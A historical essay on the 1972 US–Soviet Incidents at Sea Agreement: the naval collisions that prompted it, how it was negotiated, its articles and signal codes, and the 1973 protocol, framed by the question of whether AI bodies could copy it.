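# The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and whether AI bodies could copy it

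## Why the two navies needed rules for meeting at sea

The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA) is a 1972 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, since succeeded by Russia. It sets rules for how the two countries' warships and military aircraft should behave when they meet away from anyone's coast. Naval officers did most of the negotiating and have run the agreement since. Complaints go through naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its embassy in the other's capital, and delegations from the two navies are supposed to meet every year to review what went wrong. Whether rival AI agencies or AI developers could run something similar depends partly on why two hostile navies agreed to it.

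### How the fleets came to meet

Ships of every country, including warships, may use the high seas, which are the waters beyond any state's territorial sea. The territorial sea is the belt of water along a coast that belongs to the coastal state, and states now recognise a limit of 12 nautical miles. During the first fifteen years of the Cold War, however, dangerous meetings between Americans and Soviets took place mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to photograph installations and locate radars, and Soviet fighters shot some of them down. More than a hundred American and Soviet airmen died in such encounters between 1945 and 1960, according to the historian and former US naval officer David Winkler, whose figure appears in the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018).

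Satellites then took over part of the spying, and the Soviet Navy began to operate farther from its own coast. When Admiral Sergei Gorshkov took command in 1956, the navy was largely an adjunct of the ground forces, according to a paper the CIA has released. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, dates the move away from the coast from July 1960, when the American submarine George Washington fired a ballistic missile from underwater. A coastal navy could do little about submarines that launched missiles from distant seas. A Russian account in the 1996 conference volume *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo* gives much the same reason for the permanent Mediterranean squadron that Moscow set up in 1967.

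Soviet spy ships built like trawlers came first, following American aircraft carriers to learn how the carriers operated. Destroyers and cruisers arrived in the mid-1960s. The Soviet merchant fleet also grew, from about two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, as Winkler reported in a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). In April and May 1970, nearly 200 Soviet vessels took part in Okean, an exercise held at the same time in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, and the Barents, Japan and Philippine seas. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Soviet Naval Activities 1970* (1971) called it easily the largest operation the Soviet Navy had ever undertaken.

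Much of the contact was shadowing, in which one side's ship followed the other's and watched it. This was most likely to become dangerous around aircraft carriers. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while aircraft take off and land, so a ship that crosses its bow can force it to turn and disrupt flight operations. American escorts responded by "shouldering", which meant moving between the shadowing ship and the carrier and refusing to give way. Soviet crews also aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares and dazzled bridge crews with searchlights.

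The Americans also provoked the Soviets. Winkler quotes Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970, as calling these encounters a "running game of chicken" that was dangerous but exhilarating, and admitting that both sides played. Zumwalt had played it himself against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. Gorshkov complained that American warships blocked Soviet vessels and aimed weapons at them, but his main complaint was about American jets flying low over Soviet ships.

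### USS Walker, May 1967

The best-documented case is a pair of collisions in the Sea of Japan, which Winkler reconstructed in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). On the morning of 10 May 1967, the American destroyer Walker was screening the carrier Hornet and had orders to keep a Soviet destroyer away. Over two hours, one observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within fifty feet. At 11:06 the ships touched and scraped along each other for about a minute. Walker lost a radio antenna, and the Soviet ship's whaleboat was left dangling in the water.

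The next day another Soviet destroyer took over, and in the late afternoon it tried repeatedly to get past Walker to the carrier. At one point it was ahead of Walker's starboard bow, then turned left. Walker signalled that the Soviet ship was running into danger and must not cross ahead. The ships collided, leaving a six-inch hole in Walker and an eight-inch hole in the Soviet ship, both above the waterline. Neither collision appears to have injured anyone.

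American accounts misidentified the first Soviet ship for decades. Winkler and the US Navy's historians call it Besslednyi, but Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, found that it was Veskii. Veskii's former commander described the collision in a Vladivostok newspaper in 2005. The second ship was Gordyi.

Each side blamed the other for the collisions. Within two minutes of the second one, the Soviet destroyer flashed a message accusing Walker of breaking the international rules of the road. Walker's captain thought nobody could have composed it so fast, and concluded that the Soviets had planned the ramming. Twenty minutes later Walker replied that the Soviet ship had broken Rule 21 by failing to hold its course and speed. Gorshkov told the newspaper Izvestia that Walker had approached with its fenders already lowered, which he took as proof that the Americans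 had meant to collide. Each side treated the other's preparations for a collision as evidence of intent, though any sensible crew in that position would have prepared for one. An American inquiry cleared Walker's captain of all blame, while Veskii's commander maintained that a Soviet film proved American guilt.

The damage was minor, but reports went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington at the highest precedence. The State Department called in the Soviet chargé d'affaires on both days, and Moscow summoned the American ambassador. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested giving captains guidance on protecting their ships, including by using weapons. Gorshkov called this irresponsible and asked readers to imagine warships opening fire whenever they collided.

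### The bomber beside USS Essex, May 1968

A year later, on 25 May 1968, the carrier Essex was flying anti-submarine patrols off Norway when a Soviet Tu-16, a reconnaissance version of a twin-engined jet bomber, made several low passes. Winkler's account, which the naval history site Station HYPO reposted as *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026), draws on the memory of an American pilot who was waiting on the catapult. He saw the top of the bomber's tail pass ahead of him, with its fuselage below the level of the flight deck. About two miles out, the bomber turned, dipped a wing into the water and crashed. All six crew members died, according to The Aviationist's *That Time A Soviet Tu-16 Badger Crashed Into The Sea* (2016).

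Nobody had fired on the Soviet aircraft that crashed near the American carrier Essex, but the Americans immediately worried that Moscow would think somebody had. They sent an urgent message to Washington to be passed to the Soviet authorities. About 100 miles away, the destroyer Warrington flagged down a Soviet destroyer to pass on the same explanation. The Soviet ship came to Essex, an American officer took the remains across by small boat, and both sides paid honours to the dead.

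It went about as well as it could have. But that depended on a Soviet ship being within reach, its captain being willing to listen, and both crews improvising well.

### Why the existing rules did not stop it

The collision regulations, the international rules of the road for shipping, already covered ships that met at sea. When two ships are on converging courses, the regulations generally require one to keep clear and the other to hold its course and speed, so that each captain can predict what the other will do. The version in force at the time had been approved by states in 1960, and the present one dates from October 1972, some months after INCSEA.

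The drafters of the collision regulations had in mind captains who wanted to avoid each other. But a captain with orders to get close to a carrier, or to stop another ship from getting close, can exploit the rules by placing his ship where the other has the duty to give way and then waiting. Both captains could also plausibly cite the regulations, as the exchange of signals after the second Walker collision showed, because fault depended on small changes of course that each side had recorded for itself.

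No outsider could give that verdict either. Under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), only a ship's own state had jurisdiction over a government ship on the high seas, and each state had a duty to see that its ships avoided collisions. Disciplining a reckless captain was therefore up to his own navy. The United States had taken some of the earlier shootings in the air to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice, but the Soviet Union refused to answer before the court and could veto any censure in the Security Council.

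Much of the harassment had nothing to do with steering. The collision regulations did not cover training a gun turret on another ship's bridge, and they did not apply to aircraft in flight. There is still no universal code for how one state's military aircraft should behave towards another's in international airspace, as Redden and Saunders (2012) point out in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*.

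### How a collision could have led to a war

Redden and Saunders explain why encounters at sea were more dangerous than the air incidents of the 1950s, which had killed airmen without leading to war. The air incidents involved a few aircraft in known places, and controllers on the ground constantly directed the pilots, so there was time to think. At sea by 1970, whole formations might be operating close together almost anywhere in the world. One captain's reaction could draw in the ships around him before anyone in Moscow or Washington knew what had happened, and both countries had large and growing nuclear arsenals.

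The most likely cause of a disaster was probably a mistake about intent. A crew that sees weapons swing towards it, or a bomber flying straight at it below deck height, has seconds to decide whether this is the usual harassment or an attack. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the agreement's purpose as keeping one commander's misstep at a tense moment from being mistaken for an act of war. It is hard to say how close the two navies came to disaster. American and Soviet warships did not fire on each other in any incident in the 1960s, so the case for the danger rests on what could have happened.

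### The offer, and why Moscow took it up

On 16 April 1968 the United States proposed talks on "safety at sea". (Winkler gives this date; the State Department's own history puts the offer in March.) The Soviet government ignored the proposal, and continued to do so after the Essex crash a month later. Incidents became less frequent from late 1968 through 1969, which Redden and Saunders credit partly to American statements of concern. The number of incidents rose again with the Okean exercise.

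On 10 November 1970, a Soviet Foreign Ministry official, Georgi Korniyenko, told the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow that the Soviet side was ready to talk. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had crossed ahead of the British carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean during flight operations. The carrier hit it, and two Soviet sailors died. Many accounts treat this collision as the trigger, and Winkler's later articles mention the two events together. In his 1996 talk, however, he rejected the connection, reasonably arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts overnight. He thought another event explained the timing better. Moscow was then releasing an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia, and the meeting about his release was a convenient occasion to agree to talks.

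Redden and Saunders name three motives that brought the two sides together. They think fear of escalation was probably the strongest, but admit that the evidence does not allow them to weigh the motives precisely.

Surveillance had also become mutual. In the 1950s the Americans did most of the watching, from a ring of bases that the Soviets could not match. By the late 1960s Soviet spy ships and long-range aircraft were working off both American coasts and around American fleets, where they were as easy to harass as their American counterparts. Both navies now risked suffering the harassment they inflicted, and rules of conduct would let both keep spying at lower risk. Of the three reasons, this one seems the most useful for understanding what kind of bargain INCSEA was, because neither side had to give up the activity that caused the trouble.

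The third motive was détente, the easing of relations around 1970. The two governments had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to begin talks on limiting nuclear arms, and an agreement on naval conduct was consistent with those efforts. Détente helps explain why Moscow accepted in 1970 an offer it had ignored in 1968, but it explains less about why Washington made the offer.

Winkler adds some motives specific to the Soviet side. Its merchant ships were exposed to American interference, and direct dealings with the US Navy would raise the Soviet Navy's standing at home and abroad. Its leaders may also have distrusted their own young captains. That idea comes from Captain Robert Congdon, an American delegate, who two decades later paraphrased what a Soviet officer had told him at a reception in Leningrad. By Congdon's account, the fleet had grown so fast that men in their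 early thirties commanded missile ships, and some lacked the maturity for it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. McKinney complains that Winkler's book uses virtually no Russian sources, and the same caution applies to most of what American writers say about Soviet motives.

### What the two sides signed

John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed INCSEA in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the Essex crash and during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The two governments agreed to follow the rules of the road, to stop simulated attacks (aiming weapons or flying attack runs at the other side without firing) and other harassment, and to handle complaints through the attachés and the annual review.

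The summit also produced two arms control agreements, which limit weapons themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement capped the number of missile launchers. INCSEA, by contrast, is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. According to the State Department's history, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, it has no direct effect on the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. Neither navy had to scrap a ship or give up a patrol area, which made the agreement much easier to accept but also allowed the naval competition to continue as before.

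Other governments soon copied the agreement. By 1996 Russia had similar agreements with eleven more countries, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. Warner later wrote that the accord had greatly reduced incidents and served as a model around the world, though he was its chief American negotiator and so not a neutral judge. Admirers most often single out its management by naval officers. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum attributes part of its success to having them in charge instead of career diplomats. Some of those officers had commanded, or would later command, ships that had to follow the agreement.

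## How the agreement was negotiated

Admirals credit naval officers for running INCSEA, and often for negotiating it too. In the usual account, officers from both sides met, kept politicians away and soon agreed on a text. William D. Smith gives this account in an encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writing that two nine-day sessions were enough because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

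The two sides probably bargained for about eighteen days. American officials had started work almost eight months before the first session, and fifteen months passed between the President's first order for a study and the signing in Moscow. The White House controlled the process for most of that time.

### Preparing in Washington

In November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry accepted the American offer and suggested meeting in Moscow early in the new year. The Americans took until 19 February 1971 to order a study of what they might propose there. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and military policy, issued the order as *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971). The memorandum gave the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence seventeen days to complete the study.

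President Nixon wanted the study to list the issues, offer alternative American proposals, estimate what the Soviets would ask for, and set out a plan for the negotiation. It also had to cover international law, maritime practice and the interests of American allies. Above all, it had to examine the "military and intelligence factors" and relate them to the wider relationship with Moscow. Only five bodies could take part: the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the council's staff. The Navy had no seat of its own, but its chief was one of the Joint Chiefs and could give his views there.

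The CIA helped write the rules on collisions at sea because they also affected intelligence gathering. A rule about how near a ship or aircraft may come limits what its crew can photograph or record, so any concession on conduct could mean collecting less intelligence.

On 26 May 1971, Nixon issued a memorandum setting out what the American delegation could and could not discuss. It is number 110 in the Nixon Library's *Background and Purpose*, a list of the formal memoranda in which he announced policy and sometimes instructed American delegates. The delegation flew to Moscow four and a half months later. McKinney, in his review of *Incidents at Sea*, calls the preparations laborious.

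### The delegations

John Warner led the American side. He was Under Secretary of the Navy during the first round and had become Secretary by the time he signed the agreement. The President appoints civilians to both posts, so Warner was a political appointee rather than a naval officer, although he is usually described as the Navy's negotiator.

His deputy, Herbert Okun of the State Department, had worked on the subject since before the talks began. In August 1970, a Soviet diplomat, Igor Bubnov, visited Okun's office. Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command relies on a State Department record of the conversation there for its history of the American offer. Moscow accepted the offer less than three months after the visit.

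Most of the negotiators below these two men were sailors. In the Canadian Naval Review (2021), Winkler describes the American team that went to Moscow as mostly naval officers. Captains Robert Congdon and Edward Day were among them. Day led the American working group on aviation safety, and his Soviet counterpart was General-Major Nikolai Vishensky, the deputy chief of staff of Soviet naval aviation.

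The Soviet Navy wanted to present the talks as its own. Its officers met the Americans at the airport with a motorcade of Zil limousines and promised to spare them the usual obstacles, because this was to be a "navy-run affair". They may well have meant it, but the Foreign Ministry had accepted the invitation on behalf of what Korniyenko called the "competent organs" of the Soviet state, and the admirals, like Warner, could not commit their government without approval from above.

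### Moscow, October 1971

Sources disagree about when the first round took place. The Federation of American Scientists gives 1 October 1971, which is almost certainly wrong. Winkler writes that the American delegation visited Leningrad on the weekend of 16 and 17 October, while the negotiations were still under way. Richard Moss of the US Naval War College, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, puts the Moscow round in the same week as the announcement that Nixon would visit the Soviet Union. The official document collection *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (Geyer, Howland and Sieg 2006) dates that announcement to 12 October.

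A nine-day session that opened on 1 October would have ended before the Leningrad weekend, even if only working days counted. So the talks must have begun around 12 October and continued into the week after the Leningrad trip. A typist may have dropped a digit from the date, but that is a guess.

Winkler reports that the two sides had agreed on most issues by the time of the Leningrad visit. The main obstacle was that the Soviets demanded fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships or aircraft, and the Americans refused.

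The working group on aviation had a harder time. Vishensky proposed that aircraft stay at least 1,500 metres from the other side's warships, which would have hampered American reconnaissance. He also wanted twelve hours' warning before a carrier launched large numbers of aircraft. Day quickly dismissed this. Having to give half a day's notice would make a carrier much less useful in a crisis, and in practice the rule would have restricted only the US Navy, because the Soviet Union had no comparable carriers.

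Day then tried a different approach, opening a session by talking about the bomber crash beside Essex. He had taken the remains across to the Soviet destroyer, and he told the group that they had to prevent such deaths in future. Vishensky became emotional and said that the body Day had returned was his son's.

Winkler writes that the two men then made progress. Their group worked out how aircraft should behave near the other side's warships, and which navigation and identification signals aircraft and ships should use when operating close together.

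This story is the best single piece of evidence that personal contact between officers helped, but it comes from Winkler, and a Soviet account would be useful. The Americans still did not accept the proposed 1,500 metres or twelve hours' warning afterwards. The two men seem to have moved on from proposals that Washington was very unlikely to approve to ones that both governments could accept.

### What the Americans were not allowed to discuss

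At the end of the Moscow round, the two delegations' chairmen signed an understanding *ad referendum*, meaning it would not be binding until their governments approved it. Warner reported to Nixon, with a supporting note from the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird. Two American memoranda from November 1971, now declassified, describe what the delegations had achieved and what they had put off.

Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of the National Security Council staff, sent the papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 4 November. *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971) summarised Warner's report. Warner thought the Soviets would withhold final approval until they saw the results of another round, in which they would expect the Americans to meet some of their concerns about encounters between the two sides' military aircraft. Nixon's decision of May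 1971 did not allow Warner to do so.

According to the second memorandum, which Sonnenfeldt attached for Kissinger to send to Nixon, the understanding reached in Moscow covered all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviets had been willing to postpone issues that the American delegation was not prepared to discuss. These issues mostly concerned encounters between aircraft and were outside Warner's instructions.

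In the first round, the officers reached a text in about nine days, partly because the Soviets postponed something important to them without giving it up. By withholding their final approval, the Soviets kept something to trade when the Americans came back with wider instructions.

Sonnenfeldt thought a more formal understanding was probably in the American interest. But he wanted the agencies to debate the advantages and risks first, and to make sure that any new position would "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". He agreed with Warner that another study was necessary.

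### A second study

Kissinger ordered the study a week later, on 11 November 1971, with a deadline of 8 December. The same five bodies took part, this time with the Defense Department as chair. In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) asked them to review the Moscow understanding, weigh the case for a second round and devise a negotiating plan with alternative packages. He asked them to pay particular attention to American military aircraft flying near Soviet military aircraft over the high seas, and to American aircraft flying near Soviet surface ships.

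He also asked whether the two sides should finalise what they had already agreed before holding further talks, but the governments did not do this. Finalising early would have suited the Americans, who had obtained most of what they wanted in Moscow, and the Soviets would have lost their leverage.

The agencies also had to consider whether to seek an understanding between the two navies, an agreement between the two governments, or something else. An agreement concluded by the navies alone was therefore still an option at the end of 1971. The governments eventually chose an agreement between governments.

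Nixon made his second decision on 11 February 1972. In October Warner had not been allowed to negotiate about encounters between aircraft, but the final agreement requires pilots to take great care when approaching the other side's aircraft as well as its ships, and it prohibits simulated attacks on both. Somebody in Washington must have widened Warner's instructions, and the agreement suggests that Nixon did so in February. By waiting, the Soviets got at least part of what they wanted.

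### Washington, May 1972

The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists gives only one date, 17 May, which was probably the last day of the round. Nine days of talks starting on the 17th would have run until the 25th, the day of the signing in Moscow, but Moss says the delegations met some days before Nixon left for the summit.

One proposal in Washington was to let other countries join. The Europeans had followed the negotiations closely from the start, partly because of the collision with Britain's Ark Royal. The Soviet representative answered that if the NATO countries joined, all the Warsaw Pact countries should too. That would have included East Germany, which the United States did not recognise, and the delegations dropped the idea.

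Day and Vishensky could not have settled the question of a wider agreement themselves, whatever its naval merits, because the dispute was about diplomatic recognition. That dispute determined who the rules would cover. Winkler thinks keeping the agreement bilateral may have been for the best, because two delegations can talk more frankly than a larger group.

The remaining dispute was over whether to set fixed distances. Moss argues that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets dropped their demand for them and accepted general rules of conduct, in return for a promise that the two sides would revisit the question.

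### The summit as a deadline

Nixon's visit to Moscow helps explain why the Soviets gave way when they did. On 12 October 1971, at about the time the delegations were starting work, he announced that he had accepted an invitation for the following May. Okun immediately concluded, "Baby, we have a deal here," because leaders like "to sign agreements at summits". Winkler quotes him in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

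Okun reasoned that the leaders' meeting gave the delegations a deadline. Without one, the dispute over distances could have dragged on for years. Both governments needed documents for the meeting, and this one limited neither side's forces. The meeting also made failure more embarrassing. The delegations dealt with fixed distances, the hardest issue, by promising to return to it later, which is the sort of compromise people make when time is short. The timing is consistent with the deadline having caused this compromise, but no available evidence proves that it did.

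For the White House, the naval talks were one of many negotiations with the Soviet Union. Six days after his second decision on incidents at sea, Nixon issued another memorandum, on reviewing American negotiations with the Soviet Union in general. The two countries eventually signed nearly a dozen agreements at the summit, and Moss writes that INCSEA was "shoehorned" in among them.

But the deadline depended on the summit and could have disappeared with it. The State Department's *Preface* to the official documents explains that Nixon insisted on linkage, the policy of tying better relations with Moscow to Soviet behaviour on other matters. Vietnam was one of those matters, and North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the spring of 1972. One of the later chapters in the documents is titled "Summit in the Balance".

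Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that one response under consideration was to harass Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba. So shortly before the Washington round, and perhaps during it, American officials were considering roughly the kind of harassment that Warner was trying to stop between the two navies. INCSEA did not protect merchant ships from simulated attacks until the two countries added a protocol in 1973. If the summit had collapsed, the officers' good relations would probably not have saved the agreement, at least not that year.

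The summit went ahead, and Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. Warner signed for the President and Gorshkov for the Soviet premier, so the agreement commits the two governments, whereas later American accords with China are between defence ministries. It took effect the day it was signed, according to the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). Nixon did not need the Senate's consent because it was an executive agreement, not a treaty.

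### Did naval officers make the deal?

The negotiators worked out much of the agreement, but Nixon and his advisers decided whether to hold talks, which subjects were open, whether to hold a second round and what kind of agreement would result.

The White House could also choose which department led a negotiation. In separate talks with the Soviet Union about commercial shipping, Nixon had a State Department representative serve as chairman, and the Commerce Department's representative acted as spokesman only on commercial matters. The directive on this, *US-Soviet Maritime Talks*, suggests that he could have done the same in the talks on incidents at sea, which the Navy Department led because the White House allowed it.

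The officers nevertheless contributed substantially. Deciding how an aircraft should operate near a warship, or which signals a crew could use in practice, required experience of flying and ship handling. Day could judge on the spot that twelve hours' warning was unacceptable, and he and Vishensky found the areas where agreement was possible. Putting diplomats in charge would have improved very little of this work and would probably have harmed some of it.

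The Navy also influenced the instructions it received from the White House. Naval intelligence supplied one of the arguments against fixed distances. Warner reported to Washington what the Soviets would want next, which led directly to the second study, and the agencies reconsidered their position.

INCSEA can therefore reasonably be called a technical accord, meaning an agreement limited to working practice and drafted and run mainly by the practitioners it binds. But the practitioners had political permission, which excluded some subjects. Lehman, a later Secretary of the Navy, praised INCSEA in 1983 as a "functional navy-to-navy process", but he was describing how it worked after eleven years in force, and the phrase fits the running of the agreement better than its negotiation. AI agencies that wanted to copy INCSEA would first need similar permission from their own governments, and could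 expect some of the subjects they most wanted to discuss to be off limits.

### Fellow seamen or rival states

In *Cold War at Sea*, Winkler (2000) argues that officers of the two navies shared a bond as seamen, which allowed them to put ideology aside and speak more frankly than people in conventional diplomatic channels.

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, takes a much less favorable view of the agreement, which he presented in a talk at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. According to the center's summary, *Beyond Competition?*, he used American government records of the negotiation to argue that each country cared more about reducing incidents in the way that best suited its other strategic and tactical aims than about joining forces against a shared danger. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension between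 them.

The memoranda of 1971 mostly support Zhang on the first point. In his first order, Nixon singled out military and intelligence factors, and Sonnenfeldt raised intelligence again after the Moscow round. Vishensky's proposals would have kept American aircraft away from Soviet ships and given Moscow advance notice of carrier operations. They also fit a wider Soviet effort to restrain the stronger US Navy. Kelly and Petersen, of the Center for Naval Analyses, note that Brezhnev proposed limits on naval deployments in the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean in 1971, the year of the Moscow round.

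American participants later told Winkler, however, that the Soviet proposal for fixed distances was probably benign and addressed a legitimate concern. Most safety rules at sea would have burdened one navy more than the other, so a rule that favoured the side proposing it could still have been a sincere attempt to improve safety.

There is no clear case in which fellow feeling between seamen shifted a position that a government held for strategic reasons, as one would expect if it had been the main force behind the agreement. The Americans changed their position on air-to-air encounters only after a five-agency study and a presidential decision, and the Soviets gave way on distances a few days before a summit. Zhang's account therefore better explains what the agreement included and left out. Winkler's is more useful for explaining how delegations that trusted each other so little could settle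 the rest in eighteen days.

Zhang's second point is a weaker criticism. The American and Soviet fleets kept shadowing each other after 1972, but neither government had promised to stop. The two navies had been trying to negotiate a less dangerous form of confrontation.

Both accounts also depend heavily on American evidence. Zhang used United States government records, and Winkler used interviews and correspondence with the American participants, including Warner, who wrote the foreword to the 2017 edition of *Incidents at Sea*. Historians still largely have to infer what instructions the Soviet delegation had and how much freedom Vishensky had to depart from them.

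## What ships and aircraft must and must not do

INCSEA has ten articles. The first six govern how captains and pilots behave, and the other four cover complaints, annual meetings, termination and a committee on fixed distances. Nearly every rule on conduct addresses something crews had been doing to each other in the 1960s.

### Who has to follow the rules

Article I defines ships, aircraft and formations. It takes its definition of a warship from the *Convention on the High Seas* (1958): the ship belongs to a navy, carries its country's outward marks, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. INCSEA also covers naval auxiliaries, such as navy-run tankers, survey ships and intelligence ships. Otherwise, Moscow might have kept its trawler-like spy ships outside the rules by passing them off as fishing boats.

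"Aircraft" means military aircraft with people on board, so the term doesn't cover drones. A formation is two or more ships that travel in an ordered arrangement and normally manoeuvre together.

### The rules for ships

Article II obliges each government to instruct its captains to observe the collision regulations strictly. This duty added little legally, because the *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1960) already applied to all vessels on the high seas. But each government now owed it directly to the other, so either navy could raise a violation with the other as a breach of their agreement.

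Article III, the longest, first requires ships operating near each other to stay well clear. The one exception is for a ship that the collision regulations require to hold its course and speed. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises this as keeping clear *by* holding course and speed, which is not quite right, because the exception only excuses a ship from turning away when the regulations require the other ship to do so. A captain could still deliberately create a situation in which the other ship has to turn away, though some later rules in the article make this less useful.

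A ship near the other side's formation must not hinder the formation's "evolutions", meaning its changes of course and arrangement. Formations, in turn, may not manoeuvre through heavy traffic where an internationally recognised separation scheme (a system of one-way shipping lanes) is in force. This rule probably benefits merchant ships more than either navy.

A separate rule requires surveillance ships to keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. They must not endanger the ships they are watching or "embarrass" them, which means hampering their movements. They must also act early to stay out of the way, unless the collision regulations require them to hold their course. The article treats surveillance as a normal activity and puts most of the burden of safety on the watcher. It gives a captain no right to order a shadowing ship to leave.

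The agreement also says that a ship must not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons at a passing ship of the other side. It may not launch any object towards that ship or shine searchlights on its bridge, where the officers steering it need to see.

The last rule for ships protects those that cannot easily turn. Ships must stay well clear of any ship that is launching or landing aircraft, or taking on fuel and stores from another ship while under way, and must not hinder its movements. Unlike the general duty to keep clear, this rule has no exception for a ship holding its course, which is important around aircraft carriers.

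### Aircraft, and warnings in advance

Under Article IV, pilots must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft, especially ships that are launching or landing aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships, or drop objects near ships in a way that endangers them. The article does not prohibit pilots from flying near a ship to photograph it.

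Article V requires ships in sight of each other to signal when they are about to launch or land aircraft. It also requires aircraft flying at night or in poor visibility to show navigation lights "whenever feasible".

Article VI covers planned dangers, such as a missile test that will make a stretch of sea unsafe. The navy responsible must warn mariners three to five days ahead through the ordinary radio broadcasts, so the warning reaches every ship in the area, not just the other navy. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the notice period applies only "as a rule", which allows a later warning when plans change.

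In Moscow, the Soviet General-Major Vishensky had asked for twelve hours' warning of large carrier launches, but neither Article V nor Article VI granted it. A carrier has to signal only when it is about to launch, and only if the other side's ship is close enough to see it. The American delegation could accept this because such a signal is enough to avoid a collision but almost no use in preparing for an air strike.

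### How one captain tells another what he is doing

Most of these duties depend on each captain knowing what the other is about to do, and in 1972 the two captains often had no common language. Merchant sailors had solved this problem long before with the International Code of Signals, which the British government first published in 1857. Each group of letters has one complete meaning, which is the same in every edition, including the Russian and English ones. A signalman looks up his message and sends its letters by flag, flashing light or radio, and a signalman on the other ship looks them up in his own edition.

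The civilian code has few signals that a carrier captain could use to announce an aircraft launch, so the two governments agreed to try out additional signals, which grew into a separate list. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020), the American edition of the code, prints 52 of them in an appendix for American and Russian naval vessels. A ship can send the group YV 1 first to show that the signal that follows comes from a local code, since the main code does not include it.

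| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RT 8, with a number | I shall approach your port side to a distance of so many hundred metres |
| RT 9, with a number | I shall cross behind you at a distance of so many hundred metres |
| RU 4 | The formation is preparing to turn to port |
| UY 1, with a course | I am preparing to launch or recover aircraft on this course |
| MH 1 | Please do not cross my course ahead of me |
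| UY 10 | I am testing my gun systems |
| ZL 1 | I have received and understood your message |

Port is the left side of a ship when facing forward, and starboard is the right. Courses are given in degrees clockwise from north (000), so due west is 270. A carrier that intends to launch aircraft while heading due west sends YV 1, UY 1 and then C270. Sending this by flashing light takes about fifteen seconds at the code's standard speed of forty letters a minute.

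A signal does not give a ship right of way. MH 1 is a request not to cross ahead, and a captain who ignores it breaks the agreement only if crossing also breaks one of the rules on conduct. ZL 1 confirms that a message arrived, not that the other captain agrees to anything. Even so, the signals make it much harder to claim a misunderstanding. If a carrier has signalled its launching course and another ship has answered ZL 1, that ship's captain can hardly argue later that the carrier's turn surprised him.

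The two governments never agreed on how close was too close, but a captain who signals RT 8 or RT 9 announces how close he will come on that particular approach. The other captain can then see whether he keeps to that distance.

Both navies still maintain the list of signals. An older version had no signal for asking to talk by voice radio, but the current one has YY 1, which a ship uses to propose talking on channel 16. It also has ZF 1, which a ship uses to announce that it wants to practise the signals with the other side. The U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea* (2021), an instruction to its own forces, reissued the list.

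### The 1973 protocol

As signed in 1972, INCSEA did not bar a destroyer from aiming its guns at the other country's merchant ships, trawlers or research vessels. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this gap came up at the first meeting of the committee set up under the agreement. In response, the two sides signed a protocol, a short addition to the agreement, in Washington on 22 May 1973. The State Department catalogue lists it as taking effect the same day.

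In the protocol, each side promised that its warships and aircraft would not make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships, or launch or drop objects near those ships in a way that endangers them. Each government also agreed to tell its own civilian ships about the agreement's safety rules.

The protocol protects civilian ships without giving them the duties that naval ships have. A trawler captain who crosses a carrier's bow does not violate INCSEA, though he may violate the collision regulations. Civilian ships also got less protection than warships. The protocol does not ban dazzling a merchant ship's bridge or set a special rule for following one closely, which leaves most dangerous manoeuvring around civilian ships to the ordinary collision regulations. It does not mention civilian aircraft.

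The Soviet Union, with its growing merchant fleet, probably gained more from the protocol than the United States did. If American officials had again considered harassing ships bound for Cuba, the protocol would have prohibited mock attacks but not other methods.

### What a crew can check, and what it has to judge

An officer on the bridge can see whether the other ship's guns are pointing at him and photograph them, and the other side can do the same. Both sides can also observe a searchlight shone on the bridge, a flare fired towards the ship, a missing signal before a launch, or a missile test that nobody announced on the radio.

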